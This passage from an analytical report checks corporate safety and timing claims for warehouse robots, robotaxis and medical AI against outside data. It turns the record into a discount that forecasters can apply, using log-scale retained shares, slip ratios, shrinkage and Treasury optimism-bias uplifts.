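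Amazon attributes much of the 2021 rise in its injury rate to hiring 400,000 people, saying that new workers get hurt more often. The share of its workers with less than six months in their role went from 39% to 51%. If those workers had twice the injury rate of everyone else, that change would explain about half of the rise. It would explain all of the rise only if their rate were nearly four times as high.

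Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says its own economists found the method flawed. After six weeks of testimony, which included evidence about the study, a judge in Washington State threw out the state's citations against Amazon, ruling that regulators had not shown its pace of work to be hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. This ruling is Amazon's strongest evidence, because both sides could present experts, but it doesn't establish that the pace is safe.

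Amazon argues more broadly that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as deliveries got faster. Instead, between 2019 and 2023, its recordable injury rate in the United States fell 28% and its lost-time rate fell 75%. The recordable figure is roughly right, since Senate staff also found a substantial fall, though they point out that 2019 was an unusually bad year to start from. However, deliveries can get faster without employees working faster. Amazon credits its faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting the number of steps between supplier and doorstep. Its injury rate could therefore have fallen while a high picking rate continued to hurt people. A better test would compare items handled per hour with injuries at each warehouse, and Amazon has the data to do it.

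### Size, goods and age

Amazon's robotic warehouses tend to handle smaller items, because it uses separate warehouses for bulky goods. Heavy goods probably cause more lifting injuries, so a comparison of all warehouses would make the robotic sites look safer even if the robots had no effect. Reveal avoided much of this problem by comparing only warehouses that ship small and medium-sized items. Amazon's 2023 statement compares robotic sites with all "non-robotics-enabled sites" without separating them by type, which may help explain why Amazon's result was the opposite of Reveal's.

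Robotic sites may also be larger and newer. A new site has many new workers, so its injury rate would be high for the first year or two even if the robots were harmless. Comparing a site's records from before and after robots arrived is more reliable. Reveal found that the rate of serious injuries at the warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after Amazon introduced robots there. But this is only one warehouse, and it probably drew attention because the increase was so large. The 2016 change in record-keeping also falls within those four years.

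### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

The best academic estimate suggests that Amazon and its critics were each partly right, because robots reduced severe injuries but increased minor ones. Gordon Burtch of Boston University, Brad Greenwood of George Mason University and Kiron Ravindran of IE University studied more than 140 American Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They counted injuries such as broken bones and falls that keep people off work as severe, and injuries such as sprains that usually lead to lighter duties as non-severe.

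George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than traditional warehouses. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some said they had to pick two to three times as fast.

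Whether robots raise the total injury rate depends on how common each kind of injury is without them. In 2020 Amazon's American operations had 2.6 lost-time and 3.3 light-duty injuries per 100 workers. If a traditional warehouse had those rates, the study's percentages imply that a robotic one would have 1.6 lost-time and 5.8 light-duty injuries, or 25% more injuries overall. The total rises whenever light-duty injuries make up more than about a third of injuries in the traditional warehouse.

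Both Amazon and the researchers judge severity largely by whether someone misses work. A worker with a bad shoulder might go home from one warehouse but take a seated job at another, so the same injury would count as severe only at the first. Robotic sites could therefore appear to prevent severe injuries if they had more light work to offer. This can't explain everything, because at the 2020 rates, moving 40% of lost-time cases into light duty would increase light-duty injuries by about 32%, well short of 77%.

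The study found a larger reduction in lost-time injuries than Amazon claimed, so the retained share is ln(0.60) / ln(0.83), or about 2.7. It found a 25% increase in recordable injuries, which gives a retained share of about −1.3. Both scores are provisional because the study ended two years before the period Amazon described, and the second also assumes the 2020 mix of injuries. Amazon's claims were also modest, so small differences produce large scores. Anyone with a reliable list of which warehouses had robots in 2022 could check that year's claims directly against OSHA's data.

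### Which warehouses Amazon compares itself with

Amazon also defends its record by comparing itself with its industry. That can't show what the robots do, but it affects how a reader should treat its safety figures generally. As with Tesla's crash rates, the result depends heavily on the comparator:

| Recordable injuries per 100 workers, 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Amazon's warehouses | 6.5 |
| All US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers | 5.4 |
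| All US warehouses | 4.8 |
| US warehouses that Amazon doesn't run | 3.7 |

Amazon prefers to be compared with the large-warehouse average of 5.4. The Senate staff object that Amazon ran 168 of the 255 warehouses of that size and employed nearly 80% of their workers, so it was mostly comparing itself with itself. Only 40% of Amazon's warehouses were that large. Amazon replies that its warehouses in the comparison average 1,400 workers, so large sites are the natural benchmark. Its injury rate was still higher than the large-warehouse average in every year from 2019 to 2023.

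Amazon's better objection to the 3.7 is that it covers only the warehousing code and so leaves out some of the company's closest competitors. Walmart, Target and Costco report most of their injuries under other industry codes. When Amazon added them for 2022, its own recordable injury rate was 22% higher than the average excluding Amazon (6.96 against 5.72 per 100 workers), and its lost-time injury rate was 59% lower (1.11 against 2.68). Light-duty injuries again explain why the two comparisons point in opposite directions. The Nation (2024) put Amazon's light-duty rate at 5.1 per 100 workers, against 1.6 at other warehouses.

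### The promise to halve injuries by 2025

In May 2021 Amazon (2021) announced a health and safety programme with the aim of cutting its recordable injury rate by 50% by 2025. It didn't name a baseline year. The rates below, from the Strategic Organizing Center, cover Amazon's American warehouses and delivery operations, excluding its delivery contractors:

| Injuries per 100 workers | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
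|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Light-duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The total fell by only about 9% in four years. Lost-time injuries more than halved, while light-duty injuries rose by about a third. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have got better at finding work for injured people. The Senate staff suspect that Amazon's first-aid clinics delay outside treatment and keep some injuries out of its records. Amazon denies this and says an OSHA investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

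Progress was faster in 2025, when Amazon reported that its recordable injury rate fell by 16% in American warehousing and 19% in delivery. Applying those cuts to the 2024 total gives about 5.0 injuries per 100 workers, 24% below 2020. Halving the 2020 rate would have brought it to 3.3. The retained share is ln(0.76) / ln(0.5), or 0.4.

Amazon measures its progress from 2019, which gives a better result than measuring from 2020. Since 2019 its recordable rate has fallen 39% in American warehousing, a score of 0.7, and 59% in delivery, which beats the target. Both starting years distort the result, because 2019 was unusually bad and pandemic policies probably made 2020 unusually good. Amazon made the promise in May 2021, so 2020 is the more natural baseline, but the promise didn't specify one, so the company could choose it afterwards. American warehouses, where the robots work, missed the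 target from either year.

Amazon also pledged in 2022 to reduce strains and similar injuries by 2025, and says its rate of them has fallen 43% since 2019. This report does not score the pledge because the published version had no numerical target. Amazon reported that these injuries, which critics link to faster work, still made up about 57% of its recordable injuries in 2024.

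## The scores side by side

The table lists every scored claim, starting with safety gains and accuracy figures, followed by launch dates. A score of 1 means the claim held up in full or the company was on time. High confidence means another careful check would probably give a similar score. Low confidence means a different reasonable assumption could change the verdict.

| Company | Claim | Outside finding | Score | Who held the data | Confidence |
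|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 17% fewer lost-time injuries at robotic sites | 40% fewer | share 2.7 | Amazon and OSHA | Low |
| Epic, revised model | AUC of 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | share 0.9–1.3 | Hospitals | Medium |
| Waymo | 79% fewer injury crashes | 81% fewer | share 1.06 | Waymo (miles), NHTSA (crash reports) | High |
| Tesla | "10x safer" | About 3x, on matching crashes | share 0.48 | Tesla | Medium |
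| Epic, original model | AUC of 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | share 0.39–0.50 | Hospitals | Medium |
| Amazon | Halve recordable injuries by 2025 | 24% below 2020 | share 0.4 | Amazon and OSHA | Medium |
| Tesla | "85% less crashes" on FSD | About 48% fewer than hand-driven Teslas | share 0.35 | Tesla | Low |
| Tesla | 43% fewer crashes on Autopilot | 10% fewer, adjusted for road type | share 0.19 | Tesla | Low |
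| Google | 17% more cancers caught with AI as second reader | 2.5% more after arbitration | share 0.15 | British screening services | Medium |
| Workado | 98% accuracy | 53% | share 0.06 | Anyone could run a test | Low |
| R2 (CAD) | 19.5% more cancers found, from doctors in Plano | 1% fewer | share −0.06 | Screening registries | Medium |
| Amazon | 15% fewer recordable injuries at robotic sites | 25% more | share −1.3 | Amazon and OSHA | Low |
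| Tesla | September 2025: no safety monitor by year end | Weeks late | slip 1.2 | Public | High |
| Aurora | Driverless trucks in late 2023 | Spring 2025 | slip 1.5 | Public | High |
| Tesla | Optimus on sale to other companies by end of 2025 | Not yet | slip at least 1.6 | Public | High |
| Foxconn | A million robots by 2014 | About 40,000 in 2016 | slip at least 1.75 | Foxconn | Medium |
| Ford | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Cancelled | slip at least 1.9 | Public | High |
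| General Motors | City robotaxis at scale in 2019 | Small paid service in 2022 | slip 2.2 | Public | Medium |
| Tesla | January 2025: unsupervised rides in June | January 2026 | slip 2.4 | Public | High |
| Tesla | Optimus doing useful factory work by end of 2024 | None by January 2026 | slip at least 2.6 | Tesla | High |
| Tesla | Texting at the wheel within two months | Not six months later | slip at least 3 | Public | High |
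| Waymo | Driverless service in Phoenix in 2018 | October 2020 | slip 3.3 | Public | High |
| Tesla | April 2019: robotaxis in 2020 | January 2026 | slip 4 | Public | High |
| Tesla | April 2020: robotaxi software that year | January 2026 | slip 8 | Public | High |
| Tesla | Chinese approval of FSD in February 2026 | Still waiting in December | slip at least 8.5 | Public | High |

Several claims have no score because the companies left out something a checker would need, such as Cruise's mileage or what Pieces counted as a severe error.

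### What the accurate claims had in common

Only Waymo's figure for injury crashes and Epic's figure for its revised model held up with at least medium confidence. Waymo's has every feature a reader might look for in a reliable figure: a published method and mileage, a comparison with human drivers on similar streets, federally required crash reports, and miles already driven in ordinary service.

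The Plano mammogram study also had nearly all of those features, but radiologists elsewhere did not find the extra cancers. A claim can seem sound on each point and still fail when it rests on one place and a few events, as that one did.

**Published method and exposure data.** Publishing data and methods lets outsiders check a claim but doesn't make it accurate. Tesla's November 2025 page gave its collisions, miles and method, yet only about a third of the effect behind its "85%" held up. Epic's claim for its revised model held up even though the model is proprietary. Outsiders can't score a crash claim at all without mileage, and secrecy about individual crashes limits them further. Nobody could review Tesla's crashes one by one, as Teoh and colleagues did with Waymo's. Senator Markey's office says this is because Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details from its federal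 reports as confidential.

The clearest warning sign in the table is a comparison of unlike things. Tesla compared different kinds of crashes or roads, and each of its three figures kept between a fifth and a half of its claimed effect. Amazon mixed different types of warehouse, and the effect reversed for injuries overall.

A robotaxi can look safer or more dangerous than human drivers depending on which reasonable benchmark is used. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA adviser, used two human crash rates in a study of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Drivers in general had 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the interstates, while ride-hail drivers had nearly 1,400. A robotaxi with a rate of 500 would crash more than twice as often as the average driver but 64% less often than the average ride-hail driver.

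**Outcomes defined independently of the system.** The support for this comes from Epic, whose figure held up only after the company adopted a stricter definition of sepsis. Epic replaced the model at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the definition contributed. The claims about CAD, Google's reader and Workado's detector all fell short, even though cancer diagnoses and the authorship of a text don't depend on the software either.

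**Results from real use.** Whether a figure came from real use doesn't separate the good claims from the bad ones. Tesla's crash figures, Amazon's injury figures and the Plano result all did. It does matter whether a person stands between the software and the outcome, as the arbitrators did with Google's reader.

Both claims that held up described results the company already had. Companies missed all 13 dates in the table, and Amazon, which promised to halve injuries, got less than halfway there on a log scale. But companies also get current figures wrong. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla was operating 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters found that the Bay Area cars were an ordinary ride-hailing service with human drivers, and in May city officials put the Austin fleet at about 50.

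### Which claims get checked

The table can include only claims that someone outside the company could check and chose to check. Suppose companies make 200 claims, half of them accurate, and outsiders check 40% of the inaccurate ones but only 10% of the accurate ones, because accurate claims look less suspicious. They will check 50 claims and find 40 wrong, so the failure rate will appear to be 80% when it is really 50%.

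The same problem affects dates, because promises that come true don't get investigated. Waymo reached its 2026 target for new cities early, and Tesla started making Cybercabs in 2026 as promised. Adding a row for each would make the lower part of the table look less bleak.

The average score can also look too favorable because disclosing mileage is voluntary, as IIHS notes. A company with a poor record has good reason to keep its mileage private, which leaves it out of the average.

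Checkers can have interests too, as the unions do at Amazon and Google's staff did in the mammography studies. The chief research officer of IIHS praises Waymo's openness in a quotation on Waymo's safety page. Quality Control Systems Corp., by contrast, declared no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors and no outside funding for its lawsuit. When a checker has an interest, it is worth looking for a second check by someone who doesn't share it.

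The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance records, provides such a check for Autopilot. It found that Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, but no significant difference in injury claims or in claims for damage to other people's property. The comparison is loose because insurance claims aren't airbag crashes, but 13% is much closer to Goodall's adjusted 10% than to Tesla's 43%.

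Waymo's row is the strongest and may be hard to repeat. Zipper (2026) argued in Bloomberg in January that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers. Six months later, the IIHS study answered much of that question, but only for crashes up to the end of 2024. Teoh and colleagues coded crash descriptions by hand, a method they call unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

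Tesla accounts for 11 of the 25 rows, and several of those are versions of one promise, so it is fairer to count each developer once. I used Tesla's median retained share, the average of Epic's two, and only the pledge for Amazon, because its other two scores are provisional. The seven developers then average about 0.4. Seven cases are too few for a precise average, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.75. That interval allows only for chance and doesn't account for how claims came to be checked.

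### Who pays for the study

Medicine has much larger samples. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

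| Industry-sponsored studies against others | Ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company studies would. It doesn't mean that companies exaggerate effects by 27%. Nineteen papers reported effect sizes, but in ways too different to combine, so the review can't be used to calculate a retained share. The interval for harms, the outcome closest to a safety claim, is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

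Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomised patients, concealed the allocation or followed people up. Company studies were more often properly blinded. The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something the standard quality checks don't cover, but they did not establish what. Companies may choose weak comparators, or may run trials of products they already expect to succeed. The first possibility would fit Tesla, which could count every crash correctly and still choose the wrong comparison.

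Newer studies support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that published their full protocol didn't have fewer favourable results (90%, compared with 84% for those that didn't publish it, a difference that could be chance). Only five trials made their data available, too few to test whether doing so makes a difference. Highly cited trials probably have favourable results more often than most, so these percentages are a poor guide to trials in general.

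*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery trials, found positive main results in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the ratio of the two rates, 1.26, is almost exactly the same as Cochrane's, so the review may have had too few trials to detect the usual gap.

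With diagnostic tools, including AI, company involvement can also raise accuracy without anyone distorting the results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review covering fungal infections of the skin, hair and nails, notes that developers who prepare the samples and run their own tool get its best performance. Errors return when ordinary clinicians use it. The review lists the authors' affiliations but doesn't calculate a ratio like Cochrane's. The tests of imaging software on outside data, where 81% of algorithms did worse, better indicate how much accuracy is lost, but they combine the effects of new operators and new patients.

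### How technology forecasts have turned out

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked the outcomes of 435 forecasts of ten years or more, drawn from 16 documents and made mostly by people who weren't selling the technology. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out. For a launch date, that is a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. Of the 13 dates in the table, only Tesla's September 2025 promise would have succeeded by this rule.

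The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, while every date in the table was too early. Company optimism is a natural explanation, but two omissions probably widen the gap. The table leaves out kept promises, as already noted. Mullins's timing errors leave out the most over-optimistic forecasts, because an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast.

Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, was cautious about it. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* argues that old forecasts are often too vague to grade, rarely come with a stated confidence, and usually have no simple baseline to compare them with. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and graders could disagree about whether that came true. Individual futurists can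 do far worse than Mullins's 37%. Luu graded several of them and put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than most. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), Albright (2002) used a panel of eight experts to assess 100 predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. The panel judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, and less than about half in every other field. Albright argues that computing forecasters had a trend to extend, because by 1967 computing power was already rising steadily and its cost steadily falling. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* found that forecasts made in the 1990s were also more accurate for information technologies than for physical ones.

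That would suggest trusting dates for software more than dates for robots. But *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts about autonomous and robotic technologies were also more accurate than average, though its data couldn't explain why. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Robotaxis and driverless trucks fit that finding, since the companies were right that both would arrive but wrong about the year.

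## How a forecaster can turn the record into a discount

In November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. To use that number, a forecaster first has to restate it so that someone could check it. The restated claim is that, per mile, Teslas on Full Self-Driving with a person supervising have one-ninth as many crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint as American vehicles in general, a rate ratio of 0.11.

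The forecaster next corrects any flaw that outsiders have already measured. Reuters found in May that Tesla was still comparing its own airbag crashes with national tow-away crashes. Benedetti's correction for that mismatch had cut an earlier "10x" claim to about 3x. If Tesla hasn't changed the comparison, the same correction cuts the 9x claim to about 2.7x, a rate ratio of 0.37.

Nobody has quantified the other problems, such as the age of the cars Tesla compares itself with, the five-second window and drivers' freedom to switch the system off in difficult traffic. A forecaster can apply a general discount to account for them. Halving the claim's remaining effect gives a rate ratio of 0.61, or 39% fewer collisions.

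The order prevents double counting. Tesla's scored crash claims have an average retained share of 0.34. Applying that share to the corrected ratio would penalise the company twice for the airbag mismatch, which is one of the reasons its scores are low. The result would be only 29% fewer collisions.

### Shrinking a claim on the log scale

Applying the discount means running the retained-share formula backwards:

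expected rate ratio = claimed rate ratio ^ retained share

With a retained share of 0.5, a claim of "80% fewer" becomes 55% fewer, because the rate ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.20^0.5 = 0.45. For a diagnostic tool, the discount applies to the part of the AUC above 0.5, so a claimed 0.85 becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.68.

The 0.5 is a judgement. The seven developers with scored claims average about 0.4, but that is too harsh for a claim that has been through the first two steps, because some of the scored claims had flaws that a forecaster would now correct separately, and outsiders tend to check claims that already look suspicious. Seven cases are too few to tell how much higher the figure should be.

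The range matters more than the midpoint. The seven scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a range meant to contain a score four times in five goes from about 0 to 1. For a claim of "80% fewer", that range covers everything from no reduction to the full 80%. Five of the seven developers' scores fall inside it, and Waymo's and R2's each miss it by 0.06.

A developer's own record can shift the midpoint. Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, which groups claims by developer and developers within a wider class, then estimates how much scores vary at each level. Judging by Epic and Tesla, the two developers with more than one usable score, claims from the same developer differ about as much as developers differ from each other. In that case, a developer's own average gets a weight of n/(n + 1), where n is the number of its claims that outsiders have checked, and the general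 midpoint of 0.5 gets the rest. Waymo has one score, 1.06, so its next claim would get a retained share of 0.78, and "80% fewer" would become 71% fewer. Epic's record is a reason for caution about this adjustment, since its score went from about 0.45 to about 1.1 between two versions of one product.

### Why impressive figures shrink

Some of the shrinkage comes from luck. Suppose 50 companies sell products that all cut injuries by 30%, and each runs a small, noisy test. The few with the best results will advertise cuts of 60% or more, and when someone repeats their tests, the results will fall back towards 30%, an effect called regression to the mean. The drop is larger when people publish or notice only results above some threshold, and statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

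van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the overestimate grows as a study's power falls. (Power is the chance that a study will detect the effect it is looking for.) They also set out the standard correction. If true effects in a field typically have size τ, and a study's chance error typically has size se, the best estimate is:

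study's estimate × τ² / (τ² + se²)

If τ is 0.5 on the log scale, an estimate with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks by half, and one with a standard error of 0.1 shrinks by 4%.

Medicine has enough trials to measure how much statistically significant results overstate true effects. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 trials from Cochrane's database. The median trial had 13% power, and a result that barely reached statistical significance typically overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.7. Trials missing from the database could make the overstatement larger, but *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) found the Cochrane data consistent with only limited publication bias.

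Luck can explain a claim like the one from Plano, where CAD found about eight extra cancers, but not Tesla's. The chance error in a log crash rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes. For the 830 collisions Tesla had counted by February 2026, that is 0.035, so the formula would hardly change the claim. Tesla's problem was bias, which more miles don't reduce. Only a record of outside checks can show how large such bias usually is, so the general discount comes from the scored claims and not from the formula.

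### When outside data arrive

A discounted claim is a starting estimate, and outside results should gradually replace it. The usual method is to average the two on the log scale, weighting each by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard error). For a claim of "80% fewer", the discounted estimate has a standard error of about 0.64, and the weights work out as follows if the human rate is exact:

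| Crashes in the outside count | Weight on the outside result | Weight on the discounted claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 71% |
| 4 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 81% | 19% |
| 50 | 95% | 5% |

After three crashes, the outsiders' count already matters more than the company's claim.

Waymo's case shows how quickly an outside study can remove most of the discount. In 2025 the company claimed 79% fewer injury crashes, which a forecaster using a discount of 0.5 would have read as 54% fewer. The IIHS study then found 81% fewer, based on 14 injury crashes. Given its interval, the study gets a weight of 84%, and combining it with the discounted claim gives an estimate of 78% fewer. This weighting assumes the outside study is unbiased. But Waymo supplied the study's mileage, so any error in that mileage would affect both figures, and counting more crashes wouldn't correct it.

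### Very small risks

The log formula needs a comparator, and claims like "less than 1 in 100,000" often have none. They also have a different weakness, which is that the reasoning behind them may simply be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of harm only if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

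P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a company claims a risk of 1 in a million. A forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the test behind the claim is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it is. The case where the test is sound adds about 1 in a million to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the claim. If the company had claimed 1 in a billion, the total would be almost the same.

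A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals get. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. Their best example is the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, which proves little because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody had it when the collider started.

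A forecaster should assign a higher probability of a flaw to a company's untested figure than to a published physics calculation. For Pieces' severe hallucination rate, a forecaster might allow a 10% chance that the company's count is badly wrong and assume that the true rate would then be close to the 2.5% that doctors at Davis found. That gives an estimated rate of 1 in 400, or 1 in 4,000 if the chance of a flaw is 1%. Both estimates depend almost entirely on the forecaster's guesses. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available, but argue that even crude ones are enough to change how people should interpret a tiny risk.

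When a company claims a risk of 1 in a million, doubt about its argument raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary risks, doubt could just as well lower the estimate as raise it, but the adjustment is small anyway.

A company can shrink the second part of the sum by providing an independent test. If each of two tests has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about 2 in a million. Two tests that share a definition of harm or a set of reviewers aren't independent, so they lower the total less.

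### Forecasting from slip ratios

The discount for a launch date is a multiplier on the time the company allowed itself. Promises that are still unmet are hard to account for. Leaving them out removes many of the worst cases, while treating their current slip ratios as final assumes that every overdue product arrived today. For the 13 dates in the table of scores, both methods give a median slip ratio of 2.4.

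Medical researchers use the Kaplan–Meier method to solve the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. An unmet promise stays in the count up to its current slip ratio and then drops out. At each slip ratio where a product arrived, the forecaster multiplies the share still undelivered by the fraction of remaining promises that weren't delivered at that ratio. Ford's cancelled car never drops out, because it will never arrive. The table below also includes two promises that companies kept, Waymo's new cities and Tesla's Cybercab production, to offset some of the bias towards failures.

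| Slip ratio | Promises still in the count | Delivered at this ratio | Share still undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 87% |
| 1.2 | 13 | 1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 12 | 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 9 | 1 | 65% |
| 2.4 | 8 | 1 | 57% |
| 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 46% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 34% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 23% |

The median is now 3.3 times the promised time. If a company promises a product in 18 months, the record suggests about a one-in-four chance that it arrives within 27 months, an even chance that it arrives within about five years, and nearly a one-in-four chance that it takes more than 12 years or never arrives. The last figure depends on only three promises, so it shows little more than that delays can be very long. A forecaster can also use the table for products that are already late. Of the promises unmet at twice the allowed time, nearly half were still unmet at four times.

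These figures depend heavily on Tesla. Leaving out one company at a time gives medians from 2.2 to 4, with the lowest when Tesla is excluded. The method also assumes that overdue promises are no worse than others at the same stage, which is probably too optimistic. For promises of only a few months, a forecaster would do better to add a delay in months than to multiply.

### The Treasury's optimism-bias uplifts

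The British government has used a discount of this kind since 2003. Planners of public projects tend to underestimate costs and delays, so the Treasury makes them add a percentage based on how far similar projects overran. The general method, reference-class forecasting, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg brought it into transport. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives these ranges, which come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald:

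| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

Planners start from the upper figure, which is the average past overrun for projects at the outline stage, and reduce it only as they deal with the causes of overruns. A specialist hospital estimated at £100 million starts at £151 million. If the planners have dealt with causes that account for 24% of the usual overrun, the uplift falls from 51% to 39%. They can make that reduction only with clear, independently verified evidence.

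HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* applies the rule against double counting to a £100 million project that starts with a £66 million uplift. When the planners find and prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million, they subtract that amount from the uplift, leaving £36 million, and add the cost of prevention to the budget. Under the current rules, in HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), public bodies should base the adjustment on their own past forecasting errors where they have that data, and use the generic percentages only where they don't.

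The "equipment and development" row, which includes software and "leading edge" projects, is closest to the companies' products. Its upper figure for time, 54%, equals a slip ratio of 1.54, far below 3.3. A promise to investors is probably more optimistic than a planner's estimate, but the gap also reflects which promises attract attention. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a report for the Department for Transport, gives delays for 1,318 IT projects worldwide. The median project was on time, and one in five took at least 58% longer than planned, but the median delay among the 36 British projects was 51%.

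The same report also covers benefits, which are more like a safety gain than costs or dates are. The median rail project delivered 30% less benefit than its planners had forecast, and the median road project 7% less.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) tested whether the uplifts improved estimates. In 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003, the average cost overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in Mott MacDonald's earlier study. This comparison makes the uplifts look more effective than they were. Park measured overruns from construction approval, while the Treasury describes the older percentages as applying to the outline stage, when estimates are rougher. Park also left out cancelled projects, and uplifts raise budgets, which makes them easier to meet.

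Park's comparison with the United States is more convincing, because it tests each country against its own target. British planners set budgets that they expected to meet half the time, and met 62% of them. American planners, who didn't use reference classes, aimed to meet 70% of theirs and met 53%. The uplifts helped much less with individual projects, which ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so a discount that is about right on average can still be badly wrong for a particular project.

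Results elsewhere are mixed. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found generally positive results, but also a Danish megaproject where the method didn't improve the estimates. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, with no overall gain.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

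The same danger applies to safety claims, and the record allows a rough test of it. For each of the seven developers, the table compares the actual score with a forecast, which is the average retained share of the other six.

| Developer | Forecast from the other six | Actual retained share | Better than face value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.28 | 1.06 | No |
| Epic | 0.33 | 0.77 | No |
| Amazon | 0.39 | 0.40 | Yes |
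| Tesla | 0.40 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Google | 0.43 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Workado | 0.45 | 0.06 | Yes |
| R2 (CAD) | 0.47 | −0.06 | Yes |

The forecasts miss by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.63 for accepting every claim in full and 0.41 for ignoring the claims altogether (a retained share of zero). The discount clearly beats accepting the claims, but with only seven cases, its small advantage over ignoring them could be luck. The ranges do better than the midpoints. For every developer except Waymo, the actual score falls within an 80% range calculated from the other six developers.

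The forecast's most serious error is on Waymo, whose 79% it would have cut to 35%, when the IIHS study found 81%. A city that relied on the forecast might have kept out robotaxis that would have prevented injuries, much as the hydropower method led to good dams being rejected. The best protection is to pay for an outside check when a discounted claim is close to the threshold for changing a decision.

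The test also covers only claims that somebody chose to check, so it says little about the rest.

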